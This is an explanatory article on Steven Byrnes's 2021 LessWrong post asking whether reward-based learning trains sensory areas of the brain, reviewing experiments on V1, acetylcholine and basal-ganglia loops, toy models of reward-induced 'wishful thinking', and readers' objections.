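# Steven Byrnes's "Is RL involved in sensory processing?" (2021)

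## What did Byrnes ask, and why did he expect the answer to be no?

Steven Byrnes published *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, a short post about learning in the brain, on the web forum LessWrong on 18 March 2021. Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) as a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute, a private research foundation.

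Sensory processing is how the brain interprets signals from the eyes, ears and other senses. Byrnes asked whether reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning from reward, helps train the brain areas that do this, or whether they learn only by predicting their own inputs. He expected the second, and admitted that he was biased because he held this view before looking at the evidence. He then skimmed several neuroscience papers that seemed to contradict him, and kept his view that "reward-based learning is not involved in sensory processing in the brain". About a year and a half later, he added a warning at the top of the post that he had learned a lot since writing it and that readers should not assume he still endorsed all of it.

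### Two ways to learn

A learning system, whether a brain or a computer program, has a very large number of adjustable settings. In a brain these are mainly the connections between nerve cells, and in an artificial neural network they are numbers called weights. Learning means changing these settings based on experience. The two kinds of learning in Byrnes's question differ in what the system receives after it makes a guess.

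In reinforcement learning, a system does something and then receives a reward, a score that can be high, low or negative. Its settings change so that whatever came before a high reward becomes more likely. The score doesn't show what would have worked better, so the system can find that out only by trying something else.

In predictive learning, also called self-supervised learning, a system guesses a part of its input that it doesn't have yet, then learns from the difference between its guess and the actual input. The input itself provides the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Taught AI Shows Similarities to How the Brain Works* describes the method as making gaps in the data and having a neural network fill them in. A language model, for example, guesses the next word of a sentence. An image system that Kaiming He and colleagues built in 2021 gets pictures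 with almost three-quarters of the area hidden, and learns from the difference between its reconstruction and the full picture. A brain could learn in the same way by guessing where a ball in flight will be a moment later and then seeing where it is.

### The parts of the brain in question

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its frontal lobe handles planning and movement, and the lobes behind it do more of the sensory processing. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. They then pass through other areas to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of vision where the brain recognises objects.

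The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep below the cortex, are central to learning from reward and depend on the signalling chemical dopamine. In his follow-up post of June 2021, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes describes Wolfram Schultz's experiments on monkeys. Schultz found a burst of dopamine when a monkey got juice it did not expect. Once the monkey had learned that a flash of light came before the juice, the burst came at the flash instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, dopamine dropped below its usual level. This pattern fits a reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected and can be positive or negative.

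### Wishful thinking

Byrnes's main reason for keeping reward out of perception is that it would cause what he calls wishful thinking. Suppose that looking at beautiful ocean scenes is rewarding, and that this reward trains the visual system. An animal can get more of the reward by walking to the sea, but its visual system only outputs interpretations, so the reward can only change how it interprets scenes. Training would converge on interpreting every scene as a beautiful ocean.

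Byrnes had already written about wishful thinking in *My computational framework for the brain* (September 2020). There he described a cortex that favours models of the world that predict correctly and also models that predict more reward. He listed a propensity to wishful thinking among the drawbacks, and thought that people do show it. He was describing the cortex as a whole, but allowed that different parts of it may get different dopamine signals, or none. In 2021 he argued, in effect, that the sensory parts should get none.

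The post has no equations, and the toy model that follows is not Byrnes's. A system looks at an image and reports either "ocean" or "not ocean". It reports "ocean" with probability q, and a single adjustable setting θ determines q:

q = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The probability is 0.5 at θ = 0. It is close to 1 for large positive values of θ and close to 0 for large negative ones. The system gets a reward of 1 whenever it reports "ocean" and 0 otherwise, whatever the image shows.

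The expected reward is then q, and its gradient (the rate at which it rises with θ) is q(1−q). A learner can follow this gradient by trial and error. Under a standard reinforcement learning rule, each rewarded report of "ocean" raises θ in proportion to 1−q, and each unrewarded report leaves θ unchanged. Since the learner reports "ocean" a fraction q of the time, the average increase in θ is proportional to q(1−q). This is positive for every q between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the image. Starting from q = 0.5 with a step size of 1, thirteen average updates take q past 0.9, whether the picture shows a car park or the sea.

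Predictive learning compares the prediction q with what the image actually shows. Let y be 1 if the image shows an ocean and 0 if it does not. The penalty is the log loss, which is −log q when there is an ocean and −log(1−q) when there is not. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. When there is no ocean, the penalty is about 4.6 for q = 0.99 and about 0.7 for q = 0.5. The update to θ that reduces this loss is proportional to y−q. If a type of hazy blue image turns out to be ocean 20% of the time, the average update is proportional to 0.2−q, which is zero when q equals the true frequency of 0.2.

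| Current q | Average push on θ from reward | Average push on θ from prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| 0.20 | +0.16 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.30 |
| 0.90 | +0.09 | −0.70 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.79 |

A brain isn't given y, so it has to use the next input instead. If the scene really is an ocean, the next input will show moving waves and a flat horizon, which it wouldn't if the scene were a car park.

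The result depends on the toy model's assumption that the reward is computed from the reading itself. If an outside judge instead looked at the scene and gave a reward of 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one, the average push would be q(1−q)(2p−1), where p is the true frequency of oceans. On images that never show an ocean, this is negative, and q falls towards 0 as it should. This reward does not produce fantasies, but it gives cruder results than prediction does. At p = 0.2, for example, it also drives q to 0, while prediction settles at 0.2.

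Byrnes wrote in a later comment under the post that the failure he had in mind requires two conditions to hold at once. The reward must depend partly on the output of the world-model, the part of a brain or AI that represents what is true and what will happen. The learning rule must also be changing that world-model to get more reward.

He conceded that the ocean was a poor example by that standard. He thinks people enjoy certain views partly because of the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure with its own simple, inborn visual processing, and that reward would not depend on how the cortex interprets the scene. He preferred the example of a child opening a report card full of A+ grades. The brainstem cannot read English, so the child's pleasure depends on the cortex having understood the card. If that pleasure also trained the areas that read the card, they would gradually learn to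 see an A+ on every card.

### How much a reward can teach

Byrnes also thought that reward is a poor way to train sensory processing, even where it does no harm. He compared it to grading a school essay. A teacher who says only that the essay was bad is giving the equivalent of a reward, and the student will find it much harder to improve than if the teacher had also said that the next essay should have shorter paragraphs.

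The difference grows with the size of the task. A system that predicts the brightness of 10,000 points in an image gets 10,000 errors, each showing whether the guess was too bright or too dark and by how much. A reward is one number for the whole image, so the system must discover by trial and error which of its many settings were responsible. *Big picture of phasic dopamine* similarly compares a test marked "B+ overall" with one that has the right answers written in.

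This argument is about efficiency, and it doesn't rule out a brain that uses both signals. In the toy model, adding reward distorts perception in proportion to the amount added. Adding a tenth of the reward push to the predictive push moves the resting point for the hazy blue images from 0.20 to about 0.22, and adding all of it moves the resting point to about 0.45. So the wishful-thinking argument is strongest against a visual system that learns from reward alone.

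### Prediction with weights

Byrnes proposed that the sensory areas use weighted predictive learning, in which some errors count for more than others and top-down attention sets the weights. In top-down attention, brain areas concerned with goals and plans direct sensory processing towards some inputs. On this view, a driver's visual system would learn more from misjudging a cyclist than from misjudging a cloud. Byrnes said he was not sure about the details.

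In the toy model, a weight multiplies the update y−q, and its effect depends on whether it varies with the outcome. If attention sets the weight before the outcome is known, by favouring one part of the scene, q still settles at the true frequency, only faster. The weight then works like a higher learning rate. In *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)*, Byrnes defines the learning rate as a multiplier on how much the settings change at each step, and points out that predictive learning has a learning rate but no reward prediction error. If the weight does depend on the outcome, q can settle away from the true frequency. For example, if the model predicts lions instead of the ocean, and a missed lion counts four times as much as an imagined one, q settles at 0.5 for a shape in the grass that is a lion 20% of the time. This is also a bias, but towards caution rather than pleasant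 sights, and q still goes to 0 where there are never any lions.

In later comments, Byrnes listed four researchers who share his view that low-level visual cortex learns by prediction: Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks; Jeff Hawkins, founder of the brain-research company Numenta; and the computational neuroscientists Blake Richards and Randall O'Reilly. This view is compatible with a role for reinforcement learning in the brain more generally. Byrnes describes the brain as a whole as a reinforcement learning agent containing a model of the world that learns by prediction.

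Richards told Quanta Magazine that he had no doubt that "90% of what the brain does is self-supervised learning". His team trained a network on video to predict an internal description of the eleventh frame from the ten before. With one processing pathway, the network became good at recognising objects but not at categorising movement. When the team split the pathway in two without changing the total number of artificial neurons, one half came to represent objects and the other movement. The team also compared the network with recordings from mice that had watched the same videos, and found that the two halves had become more like the matching regions of mouse visual cortex.

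So prediction alone can produce a division of labour like the one in real visual systems. This is encouraging for Byrnes, but it does not show that the mouse's cortex developed its division in the same way. Josh McDermott, a computational neuroscientist at MIT, is more doubtful about the likeness. His laboratory makes artificial sounds and images that people perceive as noise but that neural networks, including those trained by prediction, cannot distinguish from real ones.

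### Where the basal ganglia send their output

Byrnes's remaining reason was that the basal ganglia send signals into the frontal lobe but not into the other lobes. He learned this after he had formed his view, and he was excited that the anatomy supported it.

Signals travel in a loop from the cortex to the striatum, which is the input stage of the basal ganglia, then through the output stage to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and back to the cortex. Shipp (2016), in *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, reviews the anatomy and finds that the input comes from a wide span of cortex, while the returning signals go mostly to frontal areas. On his account, a frontal area signals a possible action, the rest of the cortex supplies the context (sensory information, the state of the body, other current plans), and the circuit estimates how much reward the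 action is likely to earn. Dopamine adjusts the connections in the striatum as results come in.

In this picture, sensory cortex provides information for the choice but is not subject to it. This fit Byrnes's view that the loops are for choosing between options, such as which action to take or which thought to think. He wrote in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that recognising an object should not be a choice: "Whatever the object is, that's the right answer!"

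The anatomy supports Byrnes less firmly than he first thought. "Predominantly" is weaker than "only", and *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* describes one loop that returns to the inferotemporal cortex, an exception he later accepted. A map of where the basal ganglia send their output also doesn't rule out reward signals reaching the sensory areas by another path. Byrnes wrote his post because he had just found a 2016 paper by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording that reported reward-driven signalling even in V1.

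## Do reward-related signals in visual cortex show that it learns from reward?

In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, a long 2016 paper about how the brain learns, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording discuss reward signalling in V1 in two short paragraphs. They write that it involves acetylcholine, a signalling chemical, and works partly through glial cells, which are brain cells other than neurons. Byrnes wrote that he was "gobsmacked" by the passage and wondered whether he was confused about everything.

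The passage also gives Byrnes some support. Marblestone and colleagues note that visual cortex seems to learn the basics of object recognition without reward, and perhaps uses reward only for finer perceptual skills. They also suggest that the brain reuses RL machinery to train local networks on signals it generates itself. For example, newborn babies look towards anything with two dark dots above a line, and an inborn detector for this pattern could reward the cortex for responding to faces. Such a reward would be less open to wishful thinking, because the cortex doesn't control the detector. But this is only a proposal, and the detector might instead just make babies look at faces more, which would give the cortex more faces to learn from.

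Byrnes skimmed four of the papers behind these claims in what he called a "very quick-and-dirty analysis". Three report experiments, and the fourth presents a theory.

### Teaching signals and learning rates

Byrnes's case rests on the difference between a signal that teaches and a signal that only sets how fast learning goes. Suppose a connection between two neurons has a certain strength, w. If reward teaches the connection, a standard form of the rule is:

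Δw = η · δ · e

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, η is the learning rate, δ is the reward prediction error, and e measures how active the connection was just before the reward. For example, an animal might expect half a drop of juice, with η = 0.1 and e = 1. If it gets a whole drop, δ = +0.5 and the connection strengthens by 0.05. If it gets none, δ = −0.5 and the connection weakens by 0.05.

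In predictive learning the change is η · (y − q), where η is the learning rate, q is the prediction and y is what happens. A signal that sets η can scale this change or stop it, but can't reverse it, because a learning rate is never negative. Byrnes makes this point in *Acetylcholine = Learning rate (aka plasticity)* to explain why dopamine, which can rise above or fall below its usual level, is not a learning rate. So a teaching signal in V1 should push in opposite directions after good and bad surprises, while a learning-rate signal should rise after both.

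Byrnes thinks that acetylcholine sets the learning rate, and that animals benefit from learning faster when something important happens. As with the lion in the grass, this can distort what an animal expects. Suppose that an event has probability p, and that the learning rate is η1 when it happens and η0 when it doesn't. The average change in q is p·η1·(1 − q) − (1 − p)·η0·q, which is zero when:

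q = pη1 / (pη1 + (1 − p)η0)

With equal rates, q settles at p. With p = 0.5 and η1 = 2η0, q settles at 2/3, so the animal overestimates how often the event happens.

The distortion leads an animal to overestimate how often events that raise the learning rate will occur. If only pleasant events raised it, the result could be a mild form of wishful thinking. Suppose a tone comes before juice half the time and before a puff of air to the face the other half, and only juice doubles the learning rate. The animal will then expect juice two times in three and air one time in three. If juice and air raise the rate equally, both estimates stay at one half. Byrnes's account therefore requires acetylcholine to respond to punishment as well as to reward.

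### Reward value or attention?

In *A unified selection signal for attention and reward in primary visual cortex* (2013), Stănişor, van der Togt and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys. As Byrnes describes the task, the monkey had to look at a dot when it appeared, and the dot's colour determined how much reward the monkey earned. V1 neurons responded more strongly to stimuli of higher value. The effects of value and attention appeared after about the same delay, and neurons that showed one effect strongly also showed the other strongly.

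Byrnes thought that attention explained the whole result. The monkeys had to look at every dot, but he argued that attention comes in degrees. Someone who loves finding pennies and merely likes finding nickels will look at both, but might keep singing in their head when they see a nickel and stop singing when they see a penny. If he is right, reward affects the frontal lobe, which then directs more or less attention to the visual cortex.

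Others independently reached a similar view. Coubard (2014), in *A unified signal of attentional control*, doubted that the design could separate attention from reward, and proposed that the signal came from the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. The review *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory* finds the same problem in many experiments. Researchers studying reward typically make one place on a screen more valuable than another. Those studying attention typically give the animal the same reason to care about one place, because they tell it which place to watch and then give most or all of the reward for events there.

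Ghosh and Maunsell (2022), in *Neuronal correlates of selective attention and effort in visual area V4*, support Byrnes's point about degrees. They separated where monkeys directed their attention from how much effort the monkeys made overall. They controlled both by changing either the difficulty of the task or the size of the reward, and the effects on neurons in V4, a stage of vision between V1 and IT, were the same either way.

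Attention doesn't seem to explain every effect of reward, though. In *Reward-Related Suppression of Neural Activity in Macaque Visual Area V4*, monkeys judged whether a pattern was moving up or down, and coloured targets showed how much each correct answer would earn. Reward suppressed activity in V4, whereas attention normally raises it. Baruchin, Alleman and Schröder (2023) found in *Reward modulates visual responses in the superficial superior colliculus of mice* that receiving water on one trial changed the responses of about 20% of visually responsive neurons on the next, usually increasing them. Neither licking nor pupil size explained this. The superior colliculus is outside the cortex, but it gets signals directly from the eye.

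Reward-related activity is also widespread. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026), in *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, analysed 54,039 recorded units (mostly single neurons) from six visual areas in 54 mice, and found that 11,032 changed their firing around a reward. About two-thirds of these, and 86% of those in V1, fired less. V1 also had the most activity that built up before the reward. The team compared rewarded trials with missed trials and with a passive replay of the same images, but mice licked only on the rewarded trials, so the comparisons don't fully separate reward from movement.

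All of these experiments measured how strongly neurons fired, not how their connections changed, so even a reward effect unrelated to attention would not show that V1 learns from reward. Byrnes's reading of the monkey experiment is plausible, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Learning when a reward will come

The second paper is harder for Byrnes to explain because it does involve learning in V1. Hangya and Kepecs explain the background in *Vision*, a 2015 commentary. In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear fitted rats with goggles that flashed light into one eye, and gave them water a few seconds later. Many V1 neurons came to signal when the water was due. Some fired more until the expected time, some fired less until then, and some peaked around it.

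Chubykin, Roach and colleagues (2013), in *A Cholinergic Mechanism for Reward Timing within Primary Visual Cortex*, tested whether this learning needs acetylcholine, which reaches V1 from the basal forebrain, a region deep in the front of the brain. When they changed the number of licks the rats needed to earn water, activity in V1 normally shifted to the new reward time. After they removed the acetylcholine input with a toxin, the activity kept signalling the old time.

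Byrnes called reward a red herring. He argued that expecting a reward shifts a rat's attention, which changes activity throughout the cortex, and that V1 learns to predict this change as it would any other input. Without acetylcholine, the learning rate is zero, so V1 keeps its old prediction. This explains the experiment on live rats well.

Shifts in attention do not explain what Chubykin and colleagues found in slices of V1 kept alive in a dish, because a slice has no frontal lobe to direct attention. They stimulated the fibres under the cortex with an electric pulse, then activated the slice's acetylcholine receptors after a fixed delay. After enough pairings, the pulse alone set off firing that lasted about as long as the delay. The timing of this activation therefore determined what the tissue learned, not just how quickly it learned.

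A later experiment in living mice supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues, whose work Hangya and Kepecs discuss, flashed a light into one eye and then used a laser to activate the fibres from the basal forebrain to V1. The mice got no water and had no task, but the same three kinds of timing activity appeared. Further training made the timing less variable, and retraining could shift it to shorter or longer intervals. Activating only the cells that release acetylcholine also produced the timing activity, although some of the activated cells were probably in V1.

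Byrnes had already allowed that acetylcholine probably does more than set the learning rate, and he could use this to repair his account. If acetylcholine also changes V1's activity directly, that change would signal to V1 that something important had just happened, and V1 could learn to predict when the signal will arrive.

Chubykin and colleagues call acetylcholine a reinforcement signal that "conveys to the cortex the outcome of behavior". That is more than Byrnes allowed. But the neurons learned when water would actually come, and nothing in the result suggests that they came to signal water earlier or more often because water is pleasant, which is the kind of learning he was worried about.

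### Acetylcholine after reward and punishment

The third paper provides a test of the learning-rate account. In *Central cholinergic neurons are rapidly recruited by reinforcement feedback*, Hangya, Ranade and colleagues trained mice to lick for water after one tone and not to lick after another. Mice that licked after the wrong tone got a mild puff of air to the face. Out of 1,580 recorded units, the team identified 34 as acetylcholine neurons by making those cells sensitive to light.

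Thirty of the 34 neurons fired after the air puff, typically within about 18 milliseconds. Responses to water varied more. Among 22 neurons in one part of the basal forebrain, 8 responded quickly and precisely, 10 later and less precisely, and 4 not at all. Responses to water were strongest when the mice had least reason to expect it. A model of surprise that ignores whether the outcome is good or bad matched these patterns well.

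This fits Byrnes's reading that acetylcholine rises after both reward and punishment, and so can't play dopamine's role. Hangya and colleagues speculate that these bursts control how much the cortex learns from its inputs without reward, which is close to Byrnes's view. The response to air was stronger and more reliable than the response to water, so the formula above implies that any bias would be towards unpleasant events.

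Two other results match his account less well. In his post on acetylcholine, Byrnes gave his impression that it rises precisely in the part of visual cortex that handles whatever an animal is attending to. But the firing of only 2 of the 34 neurons predicted how fast a mouse would react to the next tone, and none predicted whether it would respond correctly. Neurons that supply different parts of the cortex also responded in nearly the same way, which looks more like a signal sent widely across the cortex than one limited to the part handling what the animal attends to.

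Acetylcholine neurons also carry information about how likely a reward is. In *Cholinergic activity reflects reward expectations and predicts behavioral responses*, they responded 151% more strongly to a tone that signalled a likely reward than to one that signalled an unlikely reward, and they also responded strongly to air puffs. *Calcium Imaging of Basal Forebrain Activity during Innate and Learned Behaviors* reports a strong response to punishment but no consistent response to a reward that well-trained mice could predict. This is roughly how a signal of importance would behave.

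### A theory that combines reward and attention

The fourth paper, *Perceptual learning rules based on reinforcers and attention* (2010), sets out a theory by Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues. In this theory, rewards and punishments release chemicals that affect learning across large areas of the brain. Feedback from attention then enables learning in the neurons that linked what the animal saw to what it did, and suppresses learning about irrelevant features.

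Byrnes wrote that everything in this paper was consistent with his view if he was reading it right, which he called "a big 'if'!" This is the least secure of his four readings. If the chemicals only determine how much the neurons learn, he is right. If they carry a reward prediction error δ, the theory's learning rule is Δw = η · δ · e, with attention helping to set e. That is reinforcement learning in the visual cortex, which he denied.

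*The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, a later paper about the same two factors, bases its reward factor on the signed reward prediction error and suggests that acetylcholine neurons, as well as dopamine neurons, may carry it. However, the responses that Hangya's team recorded fit only the size of the error, not its direction.

Byrnes's distinction also appears in earlier research on perceptual learning, which is improvement through practice at seeing or hearing fine differences. According to *Augmented Hebbian reweighting* (2010), Herzog and Fahle proposed in 1998 that telling people whether they were right changes how fast they learn without acting as a teaching signal. They proposed this because the results fitted neither learning purely from right answers nor learning purely without them.

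Importance can't affect perceptual learning only through attention. Seitz and Watanabe (2005) describe experiments in which people got better at perceiving a task-irrelevant feature that they were not focusing on. In Roelfsema's theory, this can happen because signals too weak to perceive escape the suppression. It could also happen if the learning rate rose across the whole cortex.

### Learning without reward

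A more direct test is to remove the reward and see what the visual cortex still learns. The early result that Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had in mind is a 2012 study by Li and DiCarlo, which suggested that visual cortex can learn, without reward, to recognise an object despite changes in its appearance.

Matteucci, Piasini and Zoccolan (2024), in *Unsupervised learning of mid-level visual representations*, review similar experiments on people. In one, viewers passively watched a face turn while it gradually changed into a different face, and came to treat the two as views of the same face. They learned this false association from the timing of the images rather than from reward, since images that follow each other closely usually show the same object. Matteucci and colleagues regard unsupervised learning, which uses neither rewards nor right answers, as the leading explanation of how experience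 shapes neurons from V1 to IT, though they think reward plays a part in fine-tuning.

In the largest test so far, *Distinct streams for supervised and unsupervised learning in the visual cortex*, Zhong and colleagues recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once while mice ran through virtual corridors with different patterns on the walls, such as leaves or circles. One group could get water by licking in the leaf corridor. The other group ran through the same corridors and never got water there.

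Most of the changes in the visual cortex appeared in both the rewarded and the unrewarded mice. They were largest in the medial higher visual areas, which receive signals after V1. Mice that had already seen the corridors without reward later learned the task much faster, so the changes that occurred without reward seem to have been useful. However, only the rewarded mice developed activity that built up in anticipation of the reward, and it appeared in the anterior visual areas.

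This is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that the visual cortex mostly learns without reward. It is weaker evidence for his claim that the cortex learns by prediction, because some kinds of unsupervised learning don't involve prediction. For example, neurons that fire together can strengthen their connections.

Madrid-Carvajal, Jeswanth and colleagues (2026), in *How reward and experience shape neural population dynamics in mouse visual cortex*, reanalysed some of the same recordings and found a larger role for reward. They looked for the few shared patterns of activity that best described the whole population, instead of counting neurons that preferred one visual pattern. After training, they needed an average of 3.00 patterns of activity for the rewarded mice and 4.17 for the unrewarded mice. The first two accounted for 90.1% of the explained variation in rewarded mice and 78.6% in unrewarded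 mice. In the rewarded mice, the dominant patterns also best distinguished leaves from circles.

Exposure may be enough for neurons to tell the corridors apart, while reward makes the difference more prominent in population activity. The reorganisation appeared in the higher visual areas but not in V1, where the number of patterns stayed stable. The analysis covers only three mice per group, and the rewarded mice were thirsty. The team corrected for running speed but did not measure arousal, whisker movements or preparation for licking. They also note that the higher areas might have received different input from elsewhere in the brain rather than changed their own connections.

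### The strongest evidence against Byrnes

A signed reward signal could reach V1. Hangya and Kepecs say that V1 gets no strong dopamine input, but the review *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* cites evidence that dopamine may sometimes drive anticipatory activity there, directly from the midbrain or through the prefrontal cortex.

Reward can also change how V1 represents what an animal sees. Henschke, Dylda and colleagues paired images with reward in mice, and the neurons that preferred those images began to respond more reliably (*Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, 2020). Byrnes could reply that the rewarded image attracted more attention and raised the learning rate, so V1 learned it better. A more reliable response to an image that is present also doesn't show that the mice would see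 it when it is absent.

The results hardest for Byrnes to explain are those in which reward and punishment affect V1 differently. In *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes*, as Byrnes would expect, V1 did not learn the timing of an outcome that didn't matter to the animal. But pairing a visual cue with something unpleasant suppressed the activity that normally continues after the cue. If acetylcholine only marks important moments, V1 should have learned the timing of the unpleasant event, just as it learns the timing of a water reward.

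Punishment doesn't always have this effect. *Learning-dependent cholinergic plasticity reconfigures cortical circuit dynamics*, a 2025 preprint, reports that when mice learned to fear a visual cue, the cue began to trigger acetylcholine release in V1, and V1 responded to it more strongly. Blocking the acetylcholine receptors removed both the stronger response and the fearful behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that acetylcholine only sets the learning rate, since here it was helping to produce a response the mice had already learned. It is also evidence against the idea that V1 responds more to whatever is rewarding, since the mice feared this cue.

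Where acetylcholine itself changes with learning may depend on the task. Another 2025 preprint, *Selective changes in cortical cholinergic signaling during learning*, followed mice as they learned a visual task and found the changes in frontal networks, where Byrnes would expect reward to matter most. A sharper test of his claim would hold attention and arousal steady and check whether V1 connections that strengthen after an unexpected reward also weaken when an expected reward doesn't come.

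## Which objections made Byrnes narrow his claim?

Byrnes changed his claim in response to readers' comments, not to any of the four papers. He added two qualifications to the post, "directly" and "low-level".

### Experts who learn to see differently

One commenter on *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* pointed out that the wishful-thinking argument is weaker if reward is only part of what trains perception. The commenter suggested that reward does play a part, because becoming skilled at something often involves learning to see it differently, and reward presumably helps people become skilled.

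The main example came from the psychologist Gary Klein. His colleague Beth Crandall studied nurses who looked after premature babies, some weighing less than two pounds. An infection can kill such a baby before antibiotics take effect, so nurses have to spot it early. Experienced nurses could do this by looking, sometimes while the tests were still negative, and the next day's test usually came back positive. They told Crandall it was intuition, but when she asked about particular cases, they could describe what had caught their attention. Almost half of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and some were the opposite of the signs in adults. For example, adults with an infection tend to become more irritable, while premature babies become less so, and a baby who always cried when lifted to be weighed might be in danger if one day it didn't.

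The commenter also quoted the chess player Josh Waitzkin, who wrote that grandmasters often consciously look at less of the board than weaker players do but see more.

Byrnes replied that reward could produce such skills without training the sensory areas. In his account, reward trains the frontal lobe to choose valuable thoughts and actions. Gathering useful information is valuable, so the frontal lobe learns to direct the eyes and attention toward it. The sensory areas still learn by prediction, but they learn faster about whatever has the person's attention. Over time they build a richer set of patterns for things that matter to the person's goals than for everything else.

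Using reward to guide attention differs from training perception on reward, as a hypothetical example (not Byrnes's) shows. Suppose a nurse's visual system starts with wrong estimates of how often two signs accompany infection, and reward leads her to attend to one sign and ignore the other. Each new case removes 10% of the remaining error for the sign she attends to and 1% for the other. After 50 cases, she has removed 99.5% of the first error and about 40% of the second. Reward influenced which sign she learned more about, but both estimates moved towards the truth.

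The nurses fit this account well, because they could learn from their prediction errors once the next day's test showed whether they had been right. But the account also makes Byrnes's claim harder to refute. If reward can affect any sensory area through attention, showing that reward improves perception doesn't contradict it. Another commenter mentioned a paper reporting that reinforcement learning still has effects in a perceptual task after performance has stopped improving. Byrnes could attribute those effects to the frontal lobe too, as part of choosing an answer.

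A commenter objected only to the idea that sensory processing should involve no reinforcement learning, and had no firm view on which part of the brain did it. Byrnes conceded that "maybe my post title was bad", since reward was involved, "just a step removed". He added a note that he had meant "directly involved".

### Reward loops in the inferotemporal cortex

Adding "directly" does not rescue Byrnes's claim if reward signals reach a visual area through the basal ganglia. A reader told Byrnes that this happens in the inferotemporal cortex, which has complete loops through the basal ganglia although it lies outside the frontal lobe. Byrnes wrote in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that he was "pretty weirded out", because these loops were supposed to be for making choices and recognising an object isn't a choice.

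He then came across something else he couldn't explain. The loops from IT pass through the tail of the caudate, part of the striatum. A paper had listed the tail as one of five regions where dopamine rises after something bad happens, rather than falling as it usually does. Byrnes thought the other four regions learned automatic reactions such as flinching. After a blow to the head, the brainstem can detect that the animal should have flinched, so a burst of dopamine in those regions would mean "flinch next time". But this did not explain the signal to IT.

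He proposed that IT helps choose which object to attend to. Suppose a lion is lying in the grass, almost perfectly hidden, and IT directs attention in a way that reveals it. Seeing a lion is frightening, so dopamine drops in the areas that make plans. But IT gets a burst of dopamine because, on his account, it is rewarded for finding something important, whether good or bad.

The proposal requires the brain to send different dopamine signals to different areas. To explain why this would be useful, Byrnes described the *Star Wars* characters Han Solo and Chewbacca flying a spaceship, with Han firing the guns and Chewbacca steering. If they share one score, Han may aim badly and still score high because Chewbacca steered well, and he will learn the wrong lesson. They would learn faster with separate scores.

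He also cited evidence from songbirds. Fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain connect to the circuits that control singing, but these neurons signalled errors in the song. Most of the neurons that connect to other movement circuits carried no information about singing. So a brain can send one circuit its own teaching signal, though this doesn't show that IT gets one.

Rewarding IT for finding lions could cause the opposite of wishful thinking, with IT detecting lions in every patch of grass. Byrnes's proposal has some protection against this, because a different part of the brain judges whether the object is dangerous or exciting. He thought this part would improve as IT kept directing attention to borderline cases. But the protection works only if this part has information besides what IT sends it. Otherwise, IT will get dopamine for false alarms. The risk would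 also be smaller if reward trained only where IT directs attention, while prediction trained what it recognises. Byrnes didn't say whether he had this division in mind.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much IT learns. According to MIT, some suspected that the visual pathways stay largely the same when an animal learns to recognise new objects, since changing them could disrupt vision in general. Others have reported changes in these areas.

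Byrnes repeated the proposal in a comment that the blogger Scott Alexander reproduced in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. The discussion was about why people avoid opening letters from the tax authorities but don't avoid seeing lions. Byrnes answered that different reward signals drive the two. High-level planning areas handle the decision to open a message, and they learn from how well life is going. IT learns from whether something scary or exciting is happening, so noticing a lion is very rewarding from IT's "own narrow perspective".

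It is unclear whether he still believes this. In January 2023 he added a warning to *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that it contained important errors. He later commented under the post that practically everything in it about brain anatomy was at least partly wrong, and sometimes very wrong. He mostly stood by its arguments for why more than one reward signal might be useful. He also named the section on separate rewards for separate circuits, which includes the proposal about IT, as the one part still worth reading for more than historical interest. He did not mention IT in either the warning or the comment.

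Because of the inferotemporal cortex (IT), Byrnes added to the original post that he should have written "low-level sensory processing". He didn't define "low-level". V1 clearly counts and IT doesn't, but he left open whether areas between them, such as V4, count.

### Learning to see from a game score

Another commenter rejected the argument from wishful thinking, writing that if reward taught a system to see oceans everywhere, that would be "a broken implementation of RL". One of the commenter's examples was AlexNet, a neural network that learned to label photographs from correctly labeled examples. Training used its errors to adjust every layer, and the first layer came to detect simple features much as V1 does. The AI company DeepMind then used the same approach for an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the score instead of from correct answers, and the approach worked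 just as well.

Byrnes replied that an Atari-playing agent avoids wishful thinking because its score comes from the game, which the agent can't change by misreading the screen. A child's pleasure at a report card has no such outside source, though Byrnes did not think the problem was unsolvable.

A simple game, which does not come from the discussion, shows the difference. A certain type of image contains a ghost with probability p. The agent reads it as "ghost" with probability q, and flees whenever it does. Fleeing costs 1 point, and staying when there is a ghost costs 10. The expected score is:

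S = −q − 10p(1 − q)

S rises with q at a rate of 10p − 1. Training on the score therefore makes the agent see ghosts more often if p is above 0.1, where they are likely enough to be worth fleeing, and less often if p is below 0.1.

Now suppose the agent also gets a pleasure of b points each time it reads an image as free of ghosts, whatever the image shows. The rate becomes 10p − 1 − b, so the agent learns to see ghosts only when p is above (1 + b)/10.

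| Pleasure from reading "no ghost" (b) | How likely a ghost must be before the agent learns to see it |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 10% |
| 1 | above 20% |
| 5 | above 60% |
| 9 or more | it never learns to |

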